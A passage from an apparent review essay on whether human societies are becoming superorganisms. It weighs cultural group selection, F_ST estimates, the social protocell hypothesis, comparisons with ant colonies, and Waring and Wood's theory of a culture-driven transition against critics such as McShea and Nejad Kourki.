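Here *b* is how many more offspring the average member has in a group where everyone carries the trait than in a group where nobody does, and *c* is how many fewer offspring a carrier has than a non-carrier in the same group. In the invented population of twenty animals, *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, so *b*/*c* is 4. *F*<sub>ST</sub> is 0.36, which means *b*/*c* needs to exceed only 1.8 for the altruists to increase, so they do.

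In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used this reasoning to compare culture with genes. They took answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on beliefs and attitudes, and calculated how much neighbouring countries differed culturally. The average *F*<sub>ST</sub> was about 0.08 for culture and about 0.005 for genes. These figures are in the table beside the Kenyan ones.

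| Groups compared | *F*<sub>ST</sub> | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented groups of ten animals | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Kenyan herding peoples, norms | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |
| Neighbouring countries, values | 0.08 | 11.5 |
| Clans or territories of one Kenyan people, norms | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Neighbouring countries, genes | 0.005 | 199 |

Bell, Richerson and McElreath thus have a good argument that, if selection between large groups shaped human cooperation, it is more likely to have acted on culture than on genes. They do not show that such selection took place. *F*<sub>ST</sub> measures differences at one moment, so we cannot learn from it alone whether the differences last or help one group prevail over another. Schools, border controls and official languages also keep modern countries distinct, and no band ever had these. The clans and territories within one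 Kenyan people are probably a closer match for neighbouring bands, although these people are herders. Among them, the benefit to the group would have to be between 16 and 499 times the individual's loss.

Proponents can reply that *c* is zero wherever punishment maintains a custom, so any difference between groups is enough for the custom to spread. But the speed at which it spreads still depends on how much the groups differ, and selection cannot favour one group's customs over another's if they are the same.

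Hewlett and colleagues provide evidence on both sides of the question of whether forager bands are units of selection. They describe several ways a whole camp teaches a child. Children may copy whatever most people do, or many people may teach one child the same lesson, as when everybody makes sounds of disgust at a child who will not share food. In theory, such teaching makes people within a culture more alike and increases the differences between cultures, and Hewlett and colleagues think it can assist group selection.

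The group whose culture becomes uniform in this way is probably larger than the band. About half of what children learn from people other than their parents comes from those who are not close relatives. When researchers asked 20 BaYaka adolescents who had taught them to hunt with spears, unrelated men of the older generation made up more than half of the answers. Skills also pass between camps through wide networks of people who visit one another on foot. If the members of a camp come from many places and teach each other's children, a technique that one band invents will soon spread beyond it.

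The norms that matter most to the argument may hardly vary among foragers. Hewlett and colleagues report that equality, sharing beyond the family and respect for personal autonomy are common to foragers in very different environments. A proponent could say that groups with these norms replaced all the others long ago, but foragers would also be alike if they had inherited these values from common ancestors, or if a mobile life with few possessions encouraged them everywhere. Respect for autonomy is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the group is a larger organism, because it means that people do not order one another about, and children may choose whom to live with if their parents divorce.

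### Whether customs have parents

Sterelny thinks inheritance is a harder condition for culture to meet than it seems, even though children grow up to speak and act like the people around them. In genetic evolution, an offspring has definite parents, and selection works by letting some lines of descent outgrow others. A young forager learns from many people and combines what they show with long practice, so a skill has no single parent.

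His 2023 paper distinguishes recipes from skills. Removing the cyanide compounds from manioc, a starchy root, is a recipe that people can follow without knowing why it works. Making a stone handaxe is a skill, because each stone has a different shape and breaks differently. Tracking is also a skill, and it has no characteristic movements for a novice to imitate. A good tracker can also read combinations of prints she has never seen, so she cannot simply have memorised what someone else did.

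Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, accept that practice and a well-stocked learning environment matter, but argue that Sterelny has shown only that copying is insufficient, so it may still be necessary. Nobody could learn a spoken language without copying its largely arbitrary sounds, so every skill that people need language to learn also depends on copying. People can also copy from more than one teacher, as when a football fan copies a chant from a whole crowd or an apprentice copies different parts of a craft from different people.

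The reply is convincing about language, and it makes cultural lines of descent more plausible than Sterelny allows. Its claims about the deep past are more modest. Moore and Tennie agree that early handaxes probably involved little copying, and they date the first signs of copying in the archaeological record to about 800,000 years ago. They discuss only how people acquire skills, not whether bands or peoples compete. If they are right, some customs descend from earlier customs, but whether groups descend from earlier groups is a separate question.

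A band could pass its way of life on to a daughter band even if no individual copied anyone accurately, as long as enough people with each necessary skill joined the daughter band. The most ambitious case for early human groups as units of selection depends on this possibility.

### The social protocell

Claes Andersson and Petter Törnberg proposed the social protocell hypothesis in 2019, and Andersson has since developed it with Tamás Czárán and others. The hypothesis is modelled on an account of how the first cells arose. In that account, small RNA molecules that could copy themselves became trapped inside bubbles of fatty membrane. As a bubble grew, it became unstable and split into two halves with similar mixtures of molecules. Molecules that helped their bubble grow therefore ended up in more bubbles. The bubbles had boundaries, reproduction and inheritance before selection had improved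 them.

Davison, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Did Human Culture Emerge in a Cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?*, argue that the social communities of early hominins did the same for traditions. They use chimpanzees as a rough guide. A chimpanzee tradition, such as a way of cracking nuts, spreads easily within a community but rarely between communities. When a community becomes too large, conflicts get out of control and it splits permanently into two roughly equal parts, each with a similar set of traditions. From about 2.5 million years ago, they suggest, selection among such communities built up systems of traditions that worked only together. Early stone-tool users had to find suitable stone, make the tools, reach a carcass and cut it up, and each step was pointless without the others. Better organisation also kept increasing the food they could get from large carcasses,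 whereas improvements in termite fishing soon stop yielding more.

In this hypothesis, the new individual is the system of traditions, which proponents call a "sociont". People remain separate individuals, not parts of the sociont, and live in partnership with it, somewhat as a host lives with a beneficial microbe.

This avoids several of the sceptics' objections. The sociont reproduces whenever a community splits, so McShea's reproductive mode applies. It also does not need faithful copying. Suppose a community of 100 people, whose way of life depends on five techniques, splits at random into halves of 50. If ten people know each technique, a daughter community has a 99.7 per cent chance of including at least one person who knows each of the five. If only three people know each technique, the chance falls to about 52 per cent. Real communities split along lines of friendship and kinship,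 which would lower these figures where skills run in families, but a widely shared way of life would nearly always survive a split. Slow generations are also less of a problem here than in the peopling of Sahul. Over two million years, hundreds of customs could become common one after another, even if each took 3,500 years.

Davison and colleagues check the proposal against seven of biologists' criteria for recognising individuals, such as boundaries, indivisibility and division of labour, and find that human culture has met them increasingly well. The exception is the criterion that all the parts should carry the same information. They expect this, because different traditions resemble the different genes that came together in the first cells, not the identical cells of a body. Some of the archaeology is suggestive. At two ancient sites in Spain, Bolomor Cave and Gran Dolina, cut marks on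 bones show lasting local butchery habits with no obvious practical purpose. Until about 50,000 years ago, people mostly moved stone for tools only within small local groups, which may mean that they had little friendly contact with other groups. Davison and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence is scarce.

The main weakness of the hypothesis is that it leaves the size of the sociont's community open. If the community is a band of about 30 people, its boundary is too weak, at least among living foragers, because people and ideas move between bands all the time. If it is everyone who shares a language, the cultural boundary is much firmer, but the group does not live together or act as one, and it is hard to say when it has split. A protocell's membrane encloses it, divides with it and keeps its contents together, so a single object has all the properties that selection requires. Among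 living foragers, these properties seem to belong to groups of different sizes.

A chimpanzee community does not have this problem, since it is closed to most outsiders and splits as a whole. Early hominin communities may have been similar, in which case they may have been units of selection for a long time before people began to move freely between bands. The stone evidence fits this, although visitors can spread ideas without carrying stone. If early communities were units of selection, the opening of group boundaries, which made it much easier for ideas to spread, would have moved human groups further from becoming a new kind of evolutionary individual.

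## The ant colony and the human society compared

Selection on a whole changes its parts. Selection on bodies turned free-living cells into skin and nerve cells, and selection on colonies turned some female ants into workers without ovaries. If selection on human communities had been similarly strong, people should show comparable changes. Biologists can look for these changes directly in the members of living colonies and societies, which takes less guesswork than estimating how often prehistoric communities split.

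Ants make the best comparison because their colonies, like human societies, consist of whole animals. *Superorganismal anisogamy*, a paper on queens and males, uses "superorganism" to mean a society whose reproducers and workers depend on each other and have permanently different bodies.

### Who can reproduce

A worker ant that lays no eggs has no young of her own to feed at the expense of the colony's brood. A sterile caste matters mainly because it removes this reason for conflict.

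West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a group to count as a new individual. The first is the familiar criterion of mutual dependence, meaning that members can no longer reproduce outside the group. The second is that conflict within the group is so slight that biologists can treat the group as a single agent maximising its own reproduction. Sterile members are neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to qualify. Some bacteria, for example, burst and die to release substances that hold back their competitors, but biologists do not count them and their surviving relatives as one organism. The table gives West and colleagues' verdicts on several animal societies.

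| Society | Mutual dependence | Negligible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Cooperative vertebrates | No | No |
| Humans | No | No |

A *Melipona* colony needs both its queen and its workers, but between 5 and 14 per cent of its members compete to become queens, which is a waste for the colony. Social aphids have little conflict, but a mother can still breed without her soldiers.

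West and colleagues attribute low conflict mostly to how groups form. A female may be able to raise either her own offspring or her mother's. If her mother mated with only one male, a full sibling is as closely related to her as her own child (*r* is 1/2 for both), so she does best by raising whichever she can raise more of. The same is true of her sisters. Insect societies with workers have evolved only where young stayed with their parents and the parents were monogamous for life, or where reproduction was asexual.

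In a forager band, by contrast, if a woman's average relatedness to her companions' children were 1/16, she would have to help raise eight extra children of theirs to make up for one of her own. Each companion would also prefer her to help that companion's own children. West and colleagues add that larger benefits cannot make up for low relatedness here. Such benefits might favour helping, but the members would still disagree about whom to help.

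Maynard Smith and Szathmáry likened human societies to insect colonies because members of both "can survive and transmit genes . . . only as part of a social group". The psychologist Michael McCullough called this a category mistake in 2014, in Edge's *Human Evolutionary Exceptionalism*. He argues that people are adapted to living in groups, but that this does not mean they need groups to reproduce. Almost any man and woman taken at random from their societies could have a child.

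McShea makes a similar point about founding a new society. Ten human adults chosen at random have a 99.8 per cent chance of including both sexes, whereas ten ants chosen at random from a colony of one queen and 10,000 workers have a 0.1 per cent chance of including the queen.

McCullough is right that a lone couple can conceive a child, but it is less clear that their line would last. The child would need years of care, and the couple would have to feed it using skills that other people had taught them. Their children would have only one another to marry. The family therefore needs other people, but does not need them to come from one particular society. For this reason, West and colleagues ask whether members depend on a defined social group. A male lion depends on lionesses, on the zebras he eats and on the grass that feeds the zebras, but the savannah is not an organism. A person can leave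 one society, join another and raise children there.

In *I'm feeling Edge-y about Human Evolutionary Exceptionalism*, a blog post about the essay, McCullough (2014) also excludes language from the list of transitions, because the description of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book refers to changes in how organisms transmit *genetic* information. This argument is weaker, because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included language on purpose.

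### When a group has adaptations of its own

The ventilation of a termite mound looks like equipment that belongs to the colony and not to any termite. In 2009, Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out when biologists are entitled to describe a trait this way. They started from George Price's equation for the change that selection makes in the average value of a trait:

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *p*<sub>i</sub>) + E[Cov(*w*<sub>ij</sub>, *p*<sub>ij</sub>)].

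Here *p*<sub>ij</sub> is how strongly member *j* of group *i* carries the trait, *w*<sub>ij</sub> is that member's expected number of offspring relative to the population average, and *p*<sub>i</sub> and *w*<sub>i</sub> are the group averages. The first term, the covariance across groups, measures selection between groups. The second, the average covariance inside groups, measures selection within them. In the invented population of twenty animals, the terms were +3 and −1.3 percentage points.

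Gardner and Grafen imagined the group as an agent that tries to leave as many descendants as possible, and listed six links that should hold between this agent's success and the fate of genes. One is that no gene changes in frequency when every group already has the best available design. All six hold if the members of each group are clones, because genetically identical members cannot outcompete one another and there is no selection within groups. Four hold if members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success, which Gardner and Grafen call repression of competition. There is again no selection within groups, but the other two links can fail because a better design may need several carriers of a rare gene in the same group, and they may not end up together. If members differ both genetically and in expected reproductive success, none of the links is guaranteed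 to hold.

Human societies clearly belong with the last case, though Gardner and Grafen do not discuss them. Proponents of a human transition would dispute this. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, argue that early human evolution led to egalitarian societies with suppressed competition, much as Wilson and colleagues do. But stopping a bully from taking all the meat does not give everyone the same expected number of children. Limiting each man to one wife comes closer, but large differences remain.

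Gardner and Grafen's 2009 analysis also undermines the use of social control as evidence of a major transition. They require selection within groups to be absent or negligible, whereas Wilson and colleagues require only that it be weaker than selection between groups. They also argue that policing and punishment cannot be adaptations of the group, because a group becomes an adapted unit only after something has suppressed its internal conflicts. On their account, honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs because doing so spreads their own genes. By the same reasoning, the beatings that Turkana age-mates give to cowards might be a step towards a higher-level individual, but they are not evidence that one exists.

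Proponents have a stronger case when the trait is a custom. West and colleagues point out that a group can act as one agent for some traits and not for others. Colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta* forage as a unit, while the queen and workers are in conflict over how many males to raise. Likewise, where fines make every villager follow the same irrigation rule, the villagers are as alike as clones with respect to that rule, and selection between villages can improve it without being opposed by selection within them. The villagers still differ in their genes and in how many children they have. West and colleagues list human cultural evolution among the cases to which nobody has yet properly applied the theory.

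The standard is also hard for ant colonies to meet. The 2009 model did not divide members into classes, so it did not strictly cover a colony with a queen. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extended it to colonies with one fertile queen and sterile workers. All six links hold in these colonies, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. Selection can act on the workers' genes only if the queen carries some of the same ones, but even low relatedness is enough. If workers lay eggs or the colony has a second queen, all six links fail. Twyman and Gardner acknowledge that colonies meeting these conditions are rare and known only among some stingless bees and some ants.

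In *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026) classified 546 ant species by their workers' physical ability to reproduce. Workers are completely sterile in 42 per cent of species. In another 47 per cent they can lay only unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and in the remaining 11 per cent they can also produce daughters. Complete sterility evolved about 17 separate times, usually step by step.

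A proponent can therefore object that a strict test of sterility would exclude most ants. Field (2025), in *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, adds that the first insect societies had no permanent castes, so we should not expect them in a species at an early stage of a transition. But Turner and colleagues infer that the earliest ant workers, though able to reproduce, rarely did so while a queen was present. Ants divided reproductive labour through behaviour before they differed in anatomy, and human societies lack even the behavioural division. McShea notes that although only women bear children, they do so for only about 30 years of their lives and can often do most other work during that time, while men in many societies invest heavily in their offspring.

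Turner and colleagues also found that larger colonies favour a sharper division between queens and workers. Some human societies have grown from bands into nations without moving towards such a division, although ten thousand years is a short time for anatomy to change.

### Castes and occupations

Biologists also judge how far a transition has gone by how members divide the tasks other than reproduction. A mammal has hundreds of cell types, while a sponge has six. Among ants, the leaf-cutter *Atta* has four castes and *Amblyopone* has none. In the most integrated colonies, members take up a role early, keep it for life and often have a body specialised for it.

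McShea's third reason for scepticism is that human specialisation is mostly behavioural and often reversible, whereas a liver cell never turns into a nerve cell. Jockeys tend to be small and bouncers large, and changing career gets harder with age. But firemen occasionally become pianists, administrators move easily between jobs, and foragers often seem able to do nearly everything their society requires.

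He connects this to reproduction through a model by the palaeontologist Carl Simpson. A colony without reproductive specialists must found each new colony from a sample of its ordinary members, and a large sample will probably include some defective ones. If 5 per cent of members are defective, a founding party of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one, compared with 5 per cent for a single founder. A colony can avoid the problem almost entirely by keeping a few sound members for reproduction. The other members can then become guards or feeders that could never found a colony.

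Simpson found the expected pattern in a sample of thousands of social and colonial species. Coral colonies have no specialised reproducers and essentially no division of labour. Bryozoans, tiny sea animals that live in colonies, have specialised reproducers and separate types of member for feeding and defence.

The model explains why human bodies have not diverged into castes, but it explains less about human trades. A human community that splits does not need to take a smith with it as long as someone can teach smithing to a child. Learning produces new specialists in each generation, as development does in an ant colony, and anyone's child can become a specialist.

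Human biology may also limit the benefit of having reproductive specialists. West and colleagues argue that specialisation is favoured when each extra unit of effort on a task brings a greater return than the last. An insect queen can turn extra food into many more eggs, whereas a woman usually bears one child at a time, so freeing a few women from all other work would add few births. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, showed that reproductive specialists can evolve in simple multicellular groups even when the benefits of specialising level off.

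McShea allows that flexible specialisation may work better than permanent specialisation, and claims only that it does not fit the pattern of earlier transitions. The contrast between ants and humans is also weaker among ant workers than between workers and queens. According to *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’*, workers in many ant species do different jobs but have the same body structure.

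It is less certain that human occupations result from selection on societies. Diehl and Preisendörfer (2025), in *Inefficiencies in the division of labour in human societies*, argue that efficiency cannot fully explain who does what, because social norms and power also affect it. A division of labour that persists because it benefits the powerful is poor evidence that selection has shaped the society as a whole.

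### What the parts have lost

A free-living cell has to do everything for itself. The single-celled *Pedinella* has two kinds of flagellum for swimming, tentacles, food compartments and several other structures. A skin cell needs few of these, because the blood brings its food and the body moves it about. McShea calls this loss of parts the complexity drain, and argues that it happens because selection on the larger whole removes parts its members no longer use. Mitochondria lost many of their bacterial ancestor's genes. The sieve cells that carry sugar through a plant have hardly any internal parts, and neighbouring cells keep them supplied.

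In some colonies, certain members lack working organs that others have. *Differential gene expression between functionally specialized polyps of the colonial hydrozoan Hydractinia* describes a relative of the jellyfish whose colonies contain four types of member that share a gut. The reproductive members have no working mouth. In some ant species, the workers lack ovaries.

McShea's fourth reason for scepticism is that human anatomy shows no loss on this scale. He considers the brain a possible exception, since he thinks human brains probably shrank over the past few thousand years, perhaps because people who rely on others need fewer abilities of their own. Domesticated mammals also keep juvenile features as adults, and Brian Hare and Vanessa Woods argue that humans domesticated themselves, so adults may have lost brain structures that once developed late. McShea finds none of this conclusive.

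Researchers dispute whether human brains shrank, and a decrease would be weak evidence for a drain because a drain reduces the number of kinds of part, while a smaller brain can have all the same regions. Brain size also varies with body size. To connect a decrease with social life, researchers would need to show that brains shrank more in large societies than among foragers of the same period, and that particular structures or abilities disappeared.

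The gut is a better candidate. McCullough mentions, in a different argument, that cooking made food easier to digest and that selection then shrank the human gut, teeth and jaw muscles. People now rely on a technique they learn from others for part of digestion, somewhat as a skin cell relies on the blood for food. But the organs shrank without disappearing, and a family can keep a fire going without belonging to anything like a colony.

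McShea argues that a person is physiologically capable of surviving alone in the wild, while no cell of the human body is, as far as anyone knows. In practice, though, few people in a modern city could feed themselves for a year without help. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* makes a stronger form of this reply, arguing that the key feature of human specialisation is irreversible interdependence between people with different cultural skills. It rejects the comparison with insect colonies because their members are close relatives, and instead compares human specialisation to the partnership of unrelated cells that produced the first complex cell, or to the evolution of separate sexes.

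The example of the sexes shows a limit to this reply. Males and females have depended on each other to reproduce for hundreds of millions of years, yet a mated pair is still two organisms. Human dependence is also easier to reverse than a mitochondrion's. A city-dweller's child who grows up among foragers can learn to forage, because city-dwellers have the capacity and lack only the knowledge. A mitochondrion has lost genes it would need to live independently, and it cannot regain them by learning.

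### How far, and by what route

As with group boundaries, McShea calls this evidence impressionistic and suggests improving it by measuring how permanent people's occupations are in different societies and counting anatomical and behavioural parts in modern humans and other hominids. The evidence on reproduction is firmer than the rest, because researchers need no special measurements to see that human societies have no worker caste.

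He has also proposed a scale for partial transitions, based on green algae. *Gonium* reaches the first step because its cells live together, unlike those of its solitary relative. *Volvox* goes further, with two cell types and an outer layer of cells that works somewhat like a tissue. Human societies clearly reach the first step. They do not reach the second, which requires members with different bodies, unless one counts the difference between the sexes.

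He leaves open two conclusions, which he considers mutually exclusive. One is that humans have not moved far towards individuality at the level of society and probably never will, because selection on societies is weak. The other is that they have moved significantly towards it, but by a route so different from earlier transitions that the usual signs are missing. In that case, he doubts that "major transition" is the right name for both the human case and the earlier ones, since it implies a similarity that may not exist.

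The second conclusion helps its defenders only if they can identify the route and say what signs it should leave instead of castes and missing parts. Most who try point to culture, and some propose people's inseparability from their groups as the sign to look for.

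## The proposal that culture is driving a human transition

Stearns suspected that the human transition had stalled partly because people move and trade between groups. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, accept that human groups mix genetically but think this no longer matters. They argue that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main system through which people inherit what keeps them alive, and that individuality is therefore shifting from the person to the cultural group. If they are right, sceptics cannot rule out a transition by showing that humans have no physical castes and have lost no organs.

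### From genes to culture

The argument begins with speed. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint with a fuller version of the theory, compare the two kinds of inheritance using an equation from animal breeding:

Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*.

Δ*Z* is how much the average of a trait changes per year, *S* is how far the individuals who pass the trait on exceed the average, *h*² is the share of the variation that they can pass on, and *G* is the generation time in years. As an invented example, suppose parents score 10 points above average on some skill, *h*² is 0.5 and *G* is 25. The average then rises by 0.2 points a year. Now suppose people learn the skill from people who are also 10 points above average, but less faithfully (*h*² is 0.25), and teach it to others a year later. The average then rises by 2.5 points a year, more than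 twelve times as fast.

Speed does not settle whether genes or culture prevails when the two interact. Waring and Wood reviewed the evidence and found only a few cases in which genes had limited culture for long, although Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson had concluded that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". The best example of such a limit is stone tools, which hardly changed for nearly 2 million years, probably because early toolmakers lacked the mental capacity to accumulate improvements. More often, culture changed genes. Dairy farming favoured a gene that lets adults digest milk. A new diet also altered how people's teeth meet, which probably allowed them to pronounce "f" and "v".

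The theory depends most on cases in which culture solves a problem before genetic selection can act, called cultural pre-emption. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, which slightly raises the chance that a daughter born this way will need one herself. Eyeglasses similarly compensate for poor eyesight, an example from the University of Maine's press release *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, which covers the version of the theory published in *BioScience* in 2025.

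The argument then moves from inheritance to individuality. Members of a group conform to one another, mark themselves off from outsiders, and run hospitals, schools and water supplies that nobody could provide alone, so as more of what people need comes from culture, more of it comes from groups. Migration does not undo this, since newcomers can adopt a group's customs. A genetic study of descendants of the Kuba kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, found that separate peoples mixed more after the state arose. Waring and Wood see this as one of many events in which genetic groups dissolved while a cultural group formed.

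The claim about inheritance is much better supported than the claim about individuality. Waring and Wood's own example of an earlier change in inheritance is the replacement of RNA by DNA, which produced no new level of organism. Much useful culture also belongs to no particular group. Any country can make eyeglasses, and once they all do, eyeglasses give none of them an advantage over the others. Waring and Wood acknowledge that the speed of the shift to groups depends on the fraction of cultural adaptations that belong to groups, and that this fraction is unknown.

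### What they would measure

The preprint defines two quantities that should rise from near 0 to near 1 during the transition. *T*<sub>P</sub> is culture's share of the differences between people that culture and genes together explain. *T*<sub>ω</sub> is the share of variation in individuals' fitness that lies between groups, so it is an *F*<sub>ST</sub> for reproductive success instead of norms. According to Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution*, the 2025 paper also proposes measuring the transition in people's traits and in their fitness.

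Waring and Wood expect the transition to have three stages. Genes first evolve a capacity for culture, then genes and culture reinforce each other, and finally culture pre-empts genetic change. They estimate that humans have recently entered the last stage but are far from completing it, and they concede that genes still play an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits. People would become parts of societal superorganisms only in the far future, if ever.

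Like every measure of heritability, *T*<sub>P</sub> has the weakness that its value depends heavily on which people researchers include. In a country where all children receive much the same schooling, schooling explains little of the variation in how well people read, and genetic differences explain more. The index would then fall just as schools became indispensable. It would rise if researchers compared people from countries with and without schools.

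A more serious problem with *T*<sub>ω</sub> is that it can be high even when groups do not reproduce. In the invented population of twenty animals, the group with eight altruists averages 13.2 offspring per animal and the other group 10.8, while altruists and non-altruists in the same group differ by only one offspring. As a result, 90 per cent of the variation in fitness lies between the groups. By this index the animals have almost finished their transition in individuality, although their groups leave no daughter groups. Waring and Wood could answer that *T*<sub>P</sub> is zero for animals without culture, so the transition they describe has not begun. But a population could score close to 1 on both indices without any group having reproduced.

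Researchers would also have to decide which groups to compare. Waring and Wood say that groups need not be any particular size, that their membership can overlap, and that corporations and nations each vary in size across five orders of magnitude. So the same person would have one *T*<sub>ω</sub> as a citizen and another as an employee.

The examples that make the theory attractive mostly concern well-being rather than fitness. In the University of Maine release, Waring asks whether your genes or your country matter more for your "personal life outcomes". Country matters greatly for health and income, but people in rich countries with good hospitals usually have fewer children than people in poor ones. This difference would still raise *T*<sub>ω</sub>, because the index counts any gap between groups, whichever group it favours.

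Waring and Wood's most useful historical example is early farming, which made the first farmers less healthy and worse nourished, while organised and well-armed farming states spread over most of the world. If groups had prospered while their members left fewer descendants, that would be strong evidence of group-level selection. But poor health does not always mean fewer children. Many archaeologists think that farmers had larger families than foragers, in which case farming could have spread because farming families multiplied. Waring and Wood plan to collect long-term data. Figures on how many surviving children early farmers had would help more than further examples of pre-emption.

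### Six steps to a global network

Carmel's *Human societal development* instead uses archaeology and written history from the last 12,000 years. He looks for three signs that organisms have become parts of something larger: size (the number of members), specialisation, and inseparability, meaning that members cannot live without the whole. He reports that the largest society has grown from hundreds of people to billions, and that inseparability became nearly complete after complex specialisation appeared in the city-states of Mesopotamia.

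He identifies six steps. Forager bands gave way to the first farming villages of the Levant, which gave way to small towns such as Jericho and Çatalhöyük. Then came city-states with writing, kingdoms such as unified Egypt, and empires such as Persia, Rome and China. The sixth step, which he proposes more tentatively, is a single global network.

In 2019 conference slides on the website of Technion, the Israeli university where he works, Carmel answered Stearns's question with "Not stalled at all. Not even for one minute." He argued that earlier transitions may have taken millions of years, but cultural and technological evolution works much faster. He compared public transport to a circulatory system, the police and army to an immune system, and electronic communication to nerves, though he noted that human societies differ from superorganisms in fundamental ways.

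Size is weak evidence by itself, since a shoal of herring can contain hundreds of millions of fish. Specialisation has clearly increased, except in reproduction, where it remains absent. Inseparability is the most promising of the three. Nejad Kourki accepts that people depend on one another more than ever and that no small group could recreate modern technology, but argues that a society does not gain the ability to produce new societies just because its members cannot manage without it.

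Societies may even reproduce less as they move through Carmel's steps. Forager bands and villages split fairly often. Some city-states founded daughter cities, as when Corinth founded Syracuse, which later founded its own towns in Sicily. Large empires have usually expanded by absorbing their neighbours. A global network could still change or collapse, but it would have no neighbours left to absorb and no others of its kind to outcompete.

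Waring and Wood's mechanism would also stop working at the sixth step, when the world merges into one network, because it needs many distinct groups that compete. They predict that cultural groups will become more sharply different from one another, which contradicts the idea that this merger is the next stage of the same transition.

### Stages in early culture

Other proponents place the transition much earlier. In *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, Davison and Michod (2023) look for it among the toolmakers of the early Ice Age. Michod did much to develop the theory of transitions in individuality, and they begin with a case they know well, the green algae related to *Volvox*.

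*Chlamydomonas* is a single-celled member of this family. When predators are about, its cells may clump together, which protects them from rotifers, tiny animals that eat single cells but cannot swallow the larger clumps. Other species always live in groups. When biologists moved a single gene that helps control cell division from a many-celled species into *Chlamydomonas*, it formed groups every time. In *Volvox*, small cells beat their whip-like flagella to keep the colony swimming while larger ones reproduce. The swimming cells leave no offspring of their own, so their success depends entirely on the colony's.

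Davison and Michod divide the process into stages. Groups form, their members cooperate, and conflicts arise that must be controlled. Labour then divides between survival and reproduction, the group's fitness separates from that of its members, and finally the group's traits become heritable. For each stage, they ask whether something similar happened to human traditions between the simple stone tools of about 2.6 million years ago and the refined handaxes that appeared about 1.7 million years ago. They use chimpanzees and bonobos to represent the starting point.

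Chimpanzees sometimes combine two traditions, forcing open a termite mound with a strong tool and then fishing for termites with a thinner one, but each technique also works alone. The early human traditions for getting meat from large carcasses depended on one another much more. Toolmaking would probably not have survived as a custom without the others, so Davison and Michod suggest that its fitness had passed to the whole set of traditions, much as a swimming cell's fitness passes to its colony.

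Davison and Michod acknowledge gaps in the comparison. They find no clear counterpart to reproductive division of labour, either among traditions or among people. Unlike the bodies of algae, sets of traditions have no known upper limit on size, and their boundaries are hard to find in modern societies. There is also very little evidence about how early human groups lived. They still conclude that their analysis supports a transition, and that the new individual may be "bio-cultural", a combination of people and the traditions they practise.

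The dependence of one tradition on another is weaker evidence of a transition than proponents suggest. A saddle is useless without a horse, but that does not make riding an organism. It is also uncertain whether people inherited traditions faithfully at the relevant time. Davison and Michod say that people copy one another faithfully, but they allow that early stone tools could have spread through individual learning and loose imitation. Moore and Tennie date the first signs of copying to about 800,000 years ago, long after handaxes appeared. Communities that split could have passed on traditions without faithful copying, as the social protocell hypothesis supposes. But those communities would then be reproducing, and the argument would again depend on how they did so.

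### Why reproduction matters to the explanation

Nejad Kourki thinks these proposals all fail for the same reason. Biologists explain why an animal's heart suits its body by pointing to many generations in which animals with slightly better hearts left more offspring. This explanation works because animals reproduce, vary and inherit. When biologists call the first many-celled bodies new individuals, they mean that these bodies had begun to do these things in their own right. Selection among bodies could then build hearts and nerves. The requirement that the whole reproduces autonomously therefore connects a transition to the adaptations that follow it.

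Like McShea and Sterelny, he points out that societies mostly grow and persist instead of reproducing. A state that doubles its territory, for example, has not produced another state. He concludes that selection among societies cannot explain how they are organised in the way that selection among organisms explains the heart.

A proponent could relax the requirement and count any cohesive group with a division of labour as a new individual. Nejad Kourki answers that the word "individual" would then lose its explanatory value. A successful company is cohesive and has specialists, but calling it an evolutionary individual does not help an economist explain how it came to be organised. Without the requirement, researchers could not distinguish a transition from the ordinary growth of institutions.

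He separately objects to Davison and Michod that a tradition is something people do, so it resembles a trait, such as a bird's song, more than it resembles a bird. Combining several traditions produces a more complicated trait. A defender could reply that genes are not organisms either, yet biologists count their union in the first cells as a transition. But cells physically copy genes, and Waring and Wood stress that culture involves no such copying, because learners watch what others do and reconstruct it for themselves. Davison and Michod finally propose that the new individual is a group of people together with its traditions. This version escapes the objection, but it requires the group to reproduce.

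Waring and Wood come closest to meeting this demand, since they hold that the transition would be complete only when groups reproduce. They argue that fertility clinics, laws and norms about family size gradually give groups control over their members' reproduction, and that this leads to reproduction by groups. But a group can control its members' births without having offspring itself. For more than three decades China limited most couples to one or two children, and this produced no daughter states. Their claim that the transition "has not stopped but is instead accelerating" may be right about the growing importance of culture, but the group reproduction that would complete the transition has not begun.

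Nejad Kourki extends his criticism to cultural group selection in general, where it is weaker. A custom such as the irrigation rule can spread between villages even if no village ever founds another. This spread can explain why the rule became common, although it does not make villages individuals. Nejad Kourki notes that models of equilibrium selection do not require groups to suppress their members' reproduction.

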